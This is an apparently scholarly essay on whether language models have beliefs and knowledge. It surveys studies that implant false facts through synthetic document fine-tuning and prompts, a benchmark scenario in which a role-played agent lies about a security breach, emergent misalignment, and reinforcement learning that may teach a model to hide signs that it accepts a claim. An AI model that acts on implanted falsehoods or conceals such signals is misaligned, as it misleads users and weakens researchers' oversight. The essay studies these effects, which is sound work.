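| A directory listing shows the file elsewhere | It uses the new location in every task | It may keep using src if the task still calls for that assumption | It uses the new location in some tasks only |
| A mistake becomes more costly | It searches more, but the implied credence stays the same | The implied credence changes | The implied credence stays the same within each task |
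| The task changes from editing the file to describing the project, with the same stakes | It gives the same location | It gives the same location, unless the new purpose calls for a different assumption | It may give a different location |

The assistant could still show an unexpected mixture of these patterns, which would be a reason to doubt that any of the three descriptions fits it.

### Facts that researchers implant

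Researchers can try to give a model a new belief and see how far it spreads, instead of looking for one it already has. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false claims and the model Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the claims were plausible reports of recent events, and others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The paper compared three methods: writing a system prompt that argued for the claim, editing the model's weights directly, and synthetic document fine-tuning, which trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the claim for granted.

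One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Besides asking the model about this, the researchers had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompt and the invented documents both influenced the model's responses to such tasks, while the direct edits mostly failed to. The researchers then challenged the claim, either by telling the model that it had just learned something false and should rely on common sense, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim. The model trained on documents usually kept it, except when the claim was absurd.

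The prompted model seems to have accepted the claim, in roughly Bratman's sense, since it used the claim while its instructions called for it and dropped it under challenge. An ordinary truth probe scored most claims as true whether the model had got them from a prompt or from training, so only the behavioural tests separated the two cases, as Friedman and Duede would expect. Slocum and colleagues had more success with stricter probes. They put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and trained the probes to find whatever distinguished the falsehoods from the truths. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about somewhat earlier events. The model may still have believed the falsehoods that were detected, because the invented documents contained more expressions of surprise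 than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

The gravity claim produced something like fragmentation. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A person who did this would puzzle us, and we would probably say they had learned a formula without deciding whether it was true.

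In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) measured a sign of acceptance, namely whether a model mentions the source of a claim when acting on it. They wanted a single model that would treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge, so they counted a response as a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning its source. The original Qwen3-8B succeeded 9 percent of the time on simple questions. When it went along with a claim, it nearly always cited the prompt, as a person might say "assuming the notes are right". After training on documents about 100 other claims, with each document's claim in the prompt, it succeeded 65 percent of the time, and after 10,000 claims, 86 percent. These beliefs withstood a user's objections less well than those from training on documents about one claim.

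Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing its prompt. This raised the success rate, but it may only have taught the model to hide this sign of acceptance, and they acknowledge that this makes the measure harder to trust. They therefore also used a method that translates activations in the model's middle layers into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent when the original model processed a false claim, but not when the trained models did. This is some evidence that the training changed more than the model's outward behavior.

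Implanted beliefs can also concern the model itself. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models trained to believe they were worthless stated a need of their own less often than models trained to believe they were worthy. The difference was 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points in four sets of results, compared with 3.9 to 7.9 for other pairs of negative and positive beliefs, so the content of the belief seems to have mattered. But the models' confidence and how readily they gave up on hard problems changed with any negative belief, so those changes look more like the effect of a general negative mood.

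### Pressure, reading and role play

A long conversation can change a model's answers without any further training. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, questioned models before and after the models debated an issue, faced ten rounds of persuasion, read at length, or did research online. They also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side. After debates about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated positions and 40.6 percent of its choices. Claude 4 Sonnet changed only 24.9 percent of its stated positions but 40.0 percent of its choices, so a researcher who only asked questions would have thought it much steadier than GPT-5. Reading and online research, which the team tested on political questions, usually had smaller effects. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be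 steadier.

Beliefs should respond to good arguments, so it can be reasonable to change one's mind during a debate. But GPT-5 was worryingly indiscriminate. It changed 72.7 percent of its positions when its opponent offered information, and between 60.8 and 65.7 percent when the opponent appealed to empathy, values, social norms or the views of prominent people. An appeal to empathy may be relevant to a moral dilemma, but it is hard to see why the views of prominent people should count for nearly as much as information.

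Smith and colleagues consider role play one of the main reasons it is harder to attribute beliefs to language models than to animals. A biologist can hide some food, let a dog see someone move it, and watch where the dog looks. The dog won't respond by playing a part, but a language model may, because it readily treats a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. When researchers change the situation to test a belief, they may change the belief, prompt the model to role-play, or give it a reason to deceive, and the output can look the same in all three cases.

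Smith and colleagues describe a prompt from an honesty benchmark that casts Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent who has covered up a security breach. When the President asked whether the documents were safe, Gemini said they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. When told after prompts from this benchmark that it could stop role-playing, the model almost always identified itself as Gemini again. In another example, the prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen even when told to stop role-playing, though strong evidence could change its answer. Telling it to "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have this effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement that it was Qwen probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its claim was an honest mistake.

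The distinction is plausible, and Gemini had little other evidence about which company was running it. But testing for persistence can't distinguish a sincere false belief from a determined lie, because a model lying about its identity would also keep up the pretence.

Chalmers argues that models are stable enough to interpret. On his view, an interpreter needs only a core of consistent behaviour, and current models have a large enough core to support many quasi-beliefs. Where a model is inconsistent, it lacks the quasi-belief in question. This view seems right about Paris and cake temperatures, and it matches how we treat people who have no settled view about something. It is less helpful in practice, because the cases people most want to settle, such as whether a model is deceiving someone, often lie outside the core or near its edge.

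### Candidates for the bearer

Some apparent instability may come from attributing beliefs to the wrong thing. If the assistant says in one conversation that the settings file is in src, and in another that it has never heard of the file, the model has given conflicting answers, but each conversation may be perfectly consistent. There are at least four candidates for what has the belief:

- The model is the set of weights, which many conversations use at once.
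- A running instance is a copy of those weights at work on particular machines.
- A thread, the candidate Chalmers favours, consists of the processing steps that one conversation ties together. It can continue when the work moves to other machines.
- A character is the person-like figure that appears in the conversation, such as the helpful assistant.

An assistant and a character it plays can differ in what they believe within a single conversation. Suppose a programmer is building an exhibit for a science museum. After the assistant has read the project's notes, she asks it to answer visitors' questions as Charles Darwin in 1882. The Darwin character says that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether.

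| Bearer | The settings file is in src | Light travels through the aether |
|---|---|---|
| The model | No, because the weights contain nothing about this disk | No, if it still represents the claim as false |
| A running instance | Yes, while it processes this conversation | No, on the same condition |
| The thread | Yes | No, if it treats Darwin's remarks as a performance |
| The assistant | Yes | No |
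| Darwin | No, because he has no idea what a settings file is | Yes |

Asking what "it" believes has no answer here until we say which bearer we mean.

### Playing a role and having a belief

Shanahan has proposed that we understand all such conversations as role play. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, summarise his view as an alternative to attributing human mental states to the system. On this view, Darwin's remark about the aether does not commit anyone or anything to the aether's existence, and the assistant's remark about the file is also part of a performance.

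Chalmers distinguishes playing a role from realizing it. An actor who plays a nurse only pretends to take a patient's temperature, but someone who learns to do everything a nurse does has become one. Similarly, when a language model acting as an assistant opens a file, it really does open it, so its work is more than a performance. It is harder to judge whether the opinions a model gives when playing Darwin are also more than a performance. Sturgeon and colleagues tested cases of this kind.

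They used 15 historical characters and claims that people of the time believed but we now know are false. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B. In one experiment, they trained it on 300 questions and answers in each character's voice. In another, they used a longer procedure that started from a written description of the character's outlook and included training on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, here harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. They had the model assert a false claim, then objected that many experts disagreed. Separately, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. They also measured how far training had moved such claims on a probe's scale from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones.

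| Training | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it | Movement towards "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short character training | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Longer character training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

The figures for emergent misalignment concern different claims, and the 0.28 covers only claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. Even so, the table shows that behaviour and probes can give different results. The longer character training produced about as much commitment as emergent misalignment but a much smaller change on the probe.

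After the short training, the model gave the character's identity 98 percent of the time when asked who it was, but defended the character's false beliefs only 14 percent of the time. It often withdrew a claim while continuing to speak as the character. It defended true claims from the same period 65 percent of the time, so it wasn't just giving in to pressure. This fits the role-play view well, because something in the system still distinguished modern facts from the script, and the distinction showed when the model was challenged. The results after the longer training are harder for the role-play view to explain.

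### Is the companion an illusion?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch accepts that a model might have brief mental states while it processes a request, but he denies that a companion or assistant persists through the conversation. In a passage quoted in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026), he points out that one reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia. Many models also send different inputs to different sub-networks. Only the written record of the conversation connects the steps, and Birch thinks a record is not enough, just as clinical notes don't make two doctors one person when one takes over the other's patient.

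Keeling and Street reply that the second doctor is a different person because she has different memories and habits. If she were an exact duplicate of the first, as one copy of a model is of another, it would be much less clear that anything had ended. The transcript also seems to preserve more than clinical notes do. A machine with the same weights can process it and recompute the activations that the first machine had at every earlier token, apart from rounding differences, whereas the second doctor can't recreate her colleague's thoughts from the notes.

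Birch's point about sub-networks proves too much. Most models with sub-networks choose them separately for each token, so the route through the network changes many times within a single sentence. If a change of route broke a mind's continuity, no character could last for a whole sentence, even on one machine. Birch could accept that conclusion, but the data centres would then be irrelevant to the argument.

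Keeling and Street think the argument is wrong about where the character exists. In their view, a character exists in the conversation rather than inside any model. It arises as the user and the model each form expectations about the other, and it is a real pattern in Dennett's sense if describing its beliefs and desires gives the best compact prediction of what happens next. They argue that some characters plausibly have minds if interpretivism is true, but they don't argue that it is true.

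Keeling and Street test this against a game of Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who can't bear bards, and Callum plays Cadenza, a servile bard who answers every question with a philosophical treatise. Callum can predict the Queen's next outburst from her wish to keep order at court. This is far easier than predicting it from Roberta's brain, so the Queen seems to pass Dennett's test. But Callum can make the same predictions from what Roberta wants and how she thinks the Queen behaves. This explanation needs two minds instead of four. It also works when the pretence breaks down, for example if Cadenza starts lecturing about fluid dynamics and Roberta stops to discuss the rules. Keeling and Street conclude that the Queen and the bard have no minds of their own.

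Keeling and Street attribute the mind in a chatbot conversation to the character, after arguing against two simpler explanations. The first is that the model is a player with a mind, acting out the character. They doubt this because several models may contribute to one character, and because, outside a dialogue, a model fine-tuned as an assistant behaves much like one that has had only the first stage of training. The second is that the user is the only player, like the stranded man in the film *Cast Away* who befriends a volleyball called Wilson. If a second castaway tried to predict what Wilson would "do", nothing would make the two men agree. But two users who disagree about whether an assistant will refuse a request can find out by making it.

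The results for the historical characters complicate this. If we predict from Darwin's beliefs alone, we will expect him to defend the aether. After the short training, a character like this usually doesn't, and we predict better by supposing that the model retains the modern facts while playing a part. This explanation doesn't require the model to have a mind, only to contain the information and use it. A thinly sketched character is then in much the same position as the Ruthless Queen. Keeling and Street similarly concede that when a model is told only that it is a pirate, we can predict its remarks without attributing beliefs to the pirate. Their case is stronger for the assistant, which developers train at length, and for characters that defend their beliefs and reason from them.

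They also allow that a character can drift gradually during a long conversation and remain the same character, as a child remains the same person while growing up. But a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training, may suddenly replace the character.

### Results that would favour each bearer

Researchers could compare the candidates by changing one thing at a time. For example, they could look at what the museum's assistant does after it finds the settings file in a new folder.

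First, they could start a new conversation with the same model and attribute to the model any belief that persists. The belief about the capital of France would persist, but the one about the file's location would not, unless the software stored the location somewhere. By this test, claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted by training also belong to the model, while those that came from a prompt belong at most to the thread or a character.

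We can test whether the running instance holds the belief by moving the conversation to another machine with the same weights. If the assistant then forgot the file, we would have a reason to attribute the belief to the instance. But we shouldn't expect it to forget as long as the whole transcript moves too, so the running instance is the weakest candidate, at least for prediction.

The researchers could separate the thread from the character by having the system switch from the assistant to Darwin in the same conversation, then asking for a change to the settings. If the system goes straight to the new folder, the thread has kept information that Darwin could not have. If Darwin is baffled and can't be persuaded to look there, the character's beliefs are the better guide to what the system will do.

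Finally, they could give the transcript to a different model and ask it to continue as the same character. Keeling and Street predict that the character can survive this change if the second model is similar enough to carry on the character's habits. Their view would gain support if the character's beliefs predicted the second model's replies as well as they had predicted the first's. If the replies instead followed whatever the second model represented as true, it would be better to treat the character as a part that each model plays in its own way.

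## Whether a system can know without believing

When a model answers "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital, we don't need a theory of belief to look the answer up in an atlas or count how many similar questions the model gets right. But most philosophers think that nobody can know something without believing it. If they are right, a model that believes nothing also knows nothing, so we can't conclude from these checks that a model knows the answer unless it also believes it.

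One can also argue from knowledge to belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects as too simple the argument that models know that Paris is the capital of France, that knowing something requires believing it, and that models therefore have beliefs. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, but it seems doubtful that the dictionary knows anything, and a model's correct answers might be like a dictionary's correct entries.

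A theory of knowledge should explain the difference, if there is one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, no theory has won general agreement, so several are worth trying on the same cases.

### Three models that answer "Canberra"

Suppose three models face the question "What is the capital of Australia, Sydney or Canberra?" and all of them answer "Canberra".

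- The reliable model has learned the capitals of nearly all countries. It gives the same answer however people word the question, and uses it in other tasks, such as addressing a letter to the Australian parliament.
- The shortcut model picks whichever city is less famous. Quiz writers like questions with a tempting wrong answer, so this works for "Toronto or Ottawa?" and "Istanbul or Ankara?" Offered Paris or Lyon as the capital of France, the model picks Lyon.
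- The inconsistent model gives the right answer here, but says no when someone asks whether Canberra is the Australian capital.

Real models have behaved like the inconsistent one. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It gave the sensible answer, the ball on the box, every time. When they used the words "sphere" and "cube" instead, it gave the opposite answer eight times out of ten. GPT-4 is an old model and this is only one pair of questions, but the results show that a correct answer to one wording can establish little about what a model knows.

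### Justified true belief

On the traditional account, a model knows that Canberra is the capital if it believes this and the belief is both true and well supported. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, a true belief without good support may as well be a lucky guess. The shortcut model therefore lacks knowledge even if it has the belief, because being less famous than Sydney is a poor reason to think a city is a capital.

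It is harder to say what would support a belief of the reliable model. A person could mention an atlas or a school lesson, but a model usually can't tell which documents its answer came from. Fierro and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, offer five formal definitions of knowledge for language models. One of them, j-knowledge, deals with justification as follows:

M j-knows p if and only if p is true, M believes p, and M, or M's inference that p, is partially interpretable.

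Interpretability seems the wrong requirement. The shortcut model's one-step inference would be easy to interpret, but anyone who interpreted it would see that the answer had no good support. The reliable model's inference might be too complicated for anyone to follow. Interpreting a model can help us find out whether its beliefs have good support, but it doesn't provide that support.

A better sign of justification is that the model's confidence responds to evidence as it should. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes's theorem states that

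P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

If evidence E is irrelevant to hypothesis H, then P(E | H) equals P(E), and by Bayes' theorem the probability of H stays the same. A report of rain in Canberra, for example, should not affect anyone's confidence that it is the capital. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) compared models' confidence after different kinds of evidence. True, relevant evidence led to high confidence and accuracy, while conflicting evidence led to inconsistent responses. Irrelevant evidence lowered confidence, contrary to the theorem, but it also lowered accuracy. Lower accuracy is some reason for lower confidence, so the models' loss of confidence may be less unreasonable than it looks.

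Even a well-supported true belief can fall short of knowledge, as Gettier showed. Suppose a model looks up Australia's capital in an almanac that is nearly always right. The almanac's editor thought the capital was Sydney, but a printing error changed the entry to Canberra. The model's answer is true and very well supported, but most philosophers would deny that the model knows it, because the model is right only by accident. A model that learned the answer from thousands of independent documents runs little risk of being right by accident in this way. The risk is greater for obscure facts that appeared in only one training document.

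Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers, on definitions of knowledge and on whether language models can know things. Surveys like this can show what specialists mean when they say that a model knows something, but not whether a particular model meets the definition, since that depends on facts about the model.

### Reliable processes

Reliabilists, such as Alvin Goldman, hold that a true belief can be knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can give reasons. This account suits language models better than the traditional one, because researchers can measure a model's accuracy but seldom know what its reasons would be.

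It is hard to decide which questions to measure reliability on. The shortcut model's score on a quiz equals the proportion of questions for which the less famous city is the right answer. If that proportion were 95 percent, the model would score 95 percent and might beat the reliable model. On a quiz about every country in the world it would do badly, since most capitals are more famous than their countries' other cities. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The process behind any single answer belongs to many types, some reliable and some not, and the theory needs a principled way to choose among them.

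With language models, part of the solution may be to find out which process produced the answer. If the shortcut model compares how famous the two cities are and never uses information about Australia's government, the relevant process is picking the less famous city, and success on trick questions doesn't make that process reliable. But then we can't measure reliability by behaviour alone, because we need to know something about the model's internals to choose a fair test.

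Reliabilism also requires belief. It explains which beliefs amount to knowledge, so it doesn't apply to a system without beliefs. If we dropped belief and said that a system knows whatever it reliably gets right, then a good thermometer would know how warm it is, and few people think it does. And the almanac is almost always right, so someone who relies on it can satisfy the basic reliabilist account and still be right about Canberra by accident.

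### Knowledge first

Timothy Williamson argues that philosophers should use knowledge to explain belief and justification, rather than start with belief and ask what turns it into knowledge, as they have been doing. On his view, knowing a proposition is a mental state in its own right, which someone can be in only if the proposition is true.

Williamson explains belief in terms of knowledge rather than the reverse, which may appeal to anyone who finds the concept of belief too disputed to build on. But he still thinks that knowledge entails belief, as Rose and Schaffer (2012) point out in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*. These positions are consistent. Being red entails being coloured, although we don't define red as coloured plus something else. So a critic who is sure that models have no beliefs can still conclude that they know nothing, and a critic who denies that models have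 mental states at all will reach the same conclusion more directly.

Fierro and colleagues turn this approach into a definition they call g-knowledge:

M g-knows p if and only if M includes p in its knowledge bank.

The bank is something like a store of known propositions that the model can draw on when needed. It might be one component of the model. In an extreme version, the model is its own bank and g-knows whatever it outputs.

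The definition doesn't require p to be true, a condition Williamson would insist on. On the extreme version, a model that answered "Sydney" would know that Sydney is the capital, and the inconsistent model would know both that Canberra is the capital and that it isn't. Adding a truth condition removes these results but leaves open what it takes for a proposition to be in the bank, which is very close to the question of what it takes for a model to believe something. For "Canberra" to count as knowledge, the reliable model must have the information in a form it can use as information about Australia, not just have the word somewhere in its weights.

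### Kate's exam

A minority of philosophers deny that knowledge requires belief. In 1966 Colin Radford described Jean, a student who is certain that he knows no English history. Asked when Queen Elizabeth died, Jean correctly answers 1603, but he feels that he is guessing. He is surprised to be right and concludes that he knew some history after all. Radford thought that Jean knew the date without believing it.

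In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) gave similar stories to people at the University of Wisconsin at Madison. In the story closest to Radford's, Kate has studied the date and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. When the teacher announces that there is one minute left, she panics, can't recall the date, and writes "1603", which she takes to be a guess. The other stories feature a man who drives out of habit towards a bridge he has read is closed, a professor who treats athletes as less able despite good evidence that they aren't, a woman who shouts in fear of a running tap after a horror film, and a husband who refuses to accept signs of his wife's affair. Each participant read one story and answered one question, about either knowledge or belief. Thirty people answered each version.

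| Story | Said the person knows | Said the person believes |
|---|---|---|
| Kate's exam | 87% | 37% |
| The closed bridge | 67% | 50% |
| The prejudiced professor | 63% | 23% |
| The horror film | 83% | 30% |
| The unfaithful wife | 87% | 67% |
| All five | 77% | 41% |

The differences for the closed bridge and the unfaithful wife were not statistically significant on their own. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel want to show that Radford's judgement is not eccentric, so that philosophers who think knowledge entails belief need to argue for it. They don't claim that surveying passers-by can settle the question. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four more studies in support of the same point.

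The blog post *knowing that p without believing that p* connects the result with an idea of Gilbert Ryle's. For Ryle, "know" describes a capacity to get things right, while "believe" describes a tendency, whether or not it gets things right. Someone can fail to use a capacity. Kate can produce the date, but at that moment she has little tendency to assert it or rely on it.

Rose and Schaffer reply that Kate does believe that Elizabeth died in 1603. She lacks an occurrent belief, a thought that she consciously endorses, but she still has the dispositional belief, because the information is in her memory and guides her "guess". Panic only masks the disposition, as careful packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking when something hits it. Rose and Schaffer ran new versions of the studies with questions that brought out dispositional belief, and most people's answers then agreed with the view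 that knowledge entails belief in this sense.

Both sides could apply their accounts of Kate to the inconsistent model. The odd wording may block the model's access to information it has, as panic did for Kate. This explanation is reasonable if the model answers correctly in nearly every other wording and the stored fact produces those answers. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel could then say that the model knows the capital but only partly believes it, and Rose and Schaffer could say that it has a masked belief. If the model says "Sydney" in most wordings, its one correct answer looks more like an accident. A capacity requires more than occasional correct answers, since random guessing would get about half of two-choice questions right.

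But Kate's case offers limited help with language models. She has many other beliefs, about the exam, her teacher and the clock, so the story shows at most that someone with beliefs can know one particular thing without believing it. It doesn't show that something with no beliefs at all can know anything. Kate's textbook also contained the date. A natural explanation of why she knew it and the book didn't is that she could have used the date in thinking and acting, and that ability is much of what people mean by belief.

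### What kind of world model

Yildirim and Paul try to separate knowledge from belief in another way, by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. One kind, instrumental knowledge, consists of a system's abilities. A model has it if it can give true and relevant answers across a suitably wide range of tasks. It does this partly by inferring what sort of task the text presents. For example, a program can translate well by learning how words and phrases correspond across languages, with little or no information about the things they describe.

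Worldly knowledge is the ordinary kind that people have. It requires using a world model, which Yildirim and Paul define more strictly than AI researchers often do. A world model has to mirror the structure of the things it represents, as on structural theories of representation, and capture in simplified form how those things affect one another. Someone who knows that a ball balances more easily on a box than a box on a ball can imagine both and work out what would happen. A system with such a model should not be confused when "ball" is changed to "sphere". GPT-4's mistake suggests that it may instead have compared how plausible the phrases sounded, which works less well for rarer phrases.

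For "Canberra", a world model might represent Australia as a country whose government has its seat in a city at a certain place on the map. Unlike the shortcut model, a language model that used this world model could work out where a new ambassador would probably live and what would change if parliament moved to Melbourne.

Yildirim and Paul think that text prediction could produce world models, because a good way to compress a large body of text is to recover the process that generated it. They cite Othello-GPT, whose activations encode the board, but add that it trained on more than a million examples from a tiny world in which each square had its own token. Natural language lacks that simplicity. In a study by Abdou and colleagues, the relations among colors inside language models matched those in human perception only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.2, even though colors have a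 simple structure and people write about them often. Yildirim and Paul expected larger models to do better. Because a detailed world model takes a lot of computation, they also expected models to acquire worldly knowledge mainly where less demanding methods would fail on common tasks. If so, the same system may have worldly knowledge of one subject and only instrumental knowledge of another.

Paul's *Knowledge in Animals and Machines* places language models in a taxonomy that begins with worms and designs a concept of "model knowledge" for them. A concept designed for a purpose, like Chalmers's quasi-belief, can be useful whether or not models know anything in the ordinary sense.

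Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object to attributing any knowledge to language models. A map doesn't know the way home, and an abacus doesn't know arithmetic. People know things by using these tools, and language models, they argue, are tools too. They also think Yildirim and Paul misuse the term "instrumental knowledge", which psychologists usually reserve for what an animal learns about the effects of its own actions. Suppose you see lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red, over and over. You can predict the next color without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing them, or what would make them stop. On their view, the ability to predict, however good, isn't enough for understanding what it is to make something happen.

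The traffic light example is a good reason not to infer causal knowledge from successful prediction, but it counts less against a system that can intervene. A coding assistant, unlike an abacus, can change a line of code, run the tests, see which ones fail and change the line back. Goddu and colleagues would answer that the assistant is still performing our tasks and so is not an agent. That answer relies on a view about agency that the argument about prediction doesn't support.

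### The verdicts compared

The table assumes that the answer is true and that no accident like the almanac's printing error lies behind it.

| Account | Reliable model | Shortcut model | Inconsistent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified true belief | Knows, if it has the belief and good support for it | Doesn't know | Probably doesn't know, because it hardly has the belief |
| Reliabilism | Knows, if it has the belief | Doesn't know, unless trick questions are the right test | Knows only if the process that gave the right answer is reliable and the belief survives the denial |
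| Knowledge first | Knows, if it can have mental states of this kind | Doesn't know | Unclear |
| Knowledge as a capacity | Knows, if the capacity is its own | Doesn't know | Knows, if the wording only blocks the capacity |
| Instrumental knowledge | Knows | Knows only if it does well on enough other tasks | Knows, at least for familiar wordings |
| Worldly knowledge | Knows only if it uses a world model | Doesn't know | Probably doesn't know |

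The accounts mostly agree about the shortcut model, and what it lacks is fairly easy to find from outside by asking about France. The reliable model passes every outside test, yet every verdict on it except one depends on a condition about what the model is like. The exception is instrumental knowledge, for which abilities are sufficient by definition. The conditions differ, but each is meant to distinguish a system that has the information from something that merely carries it, such as a thermometer or a textbook.

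The best candidate is the condition that a single stored item serve many purposes, which would also keep Block's lookup table from being in a K-STATE. The reliable model's quiz answer, its letter to parliament and its guess about the ambassador's home should all depend on the same item. But a state that meets this condition also meets most of representationalists' requirements for belief.

Attributing knowledge to models therefore avoids only some of the objections to attributing belief. Some critics deny that models have beliefs on the grounds that they feel no surprise, or that their answers vary too much with the wording. These critics could still accept Ryle's idea and grant that a model has the capacity to get Australia's capital right. But critics who think a model isn't an agent that could have beliefs, as Goddu and colleagues do, will deny that it has knowledge too. Outside checks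 also work only for some answers. We can confirm that Canberra is the capital, but when a model answers a question that nobody else can answer, we have to infer its reliability from easier questions, which it may answer by a different process.
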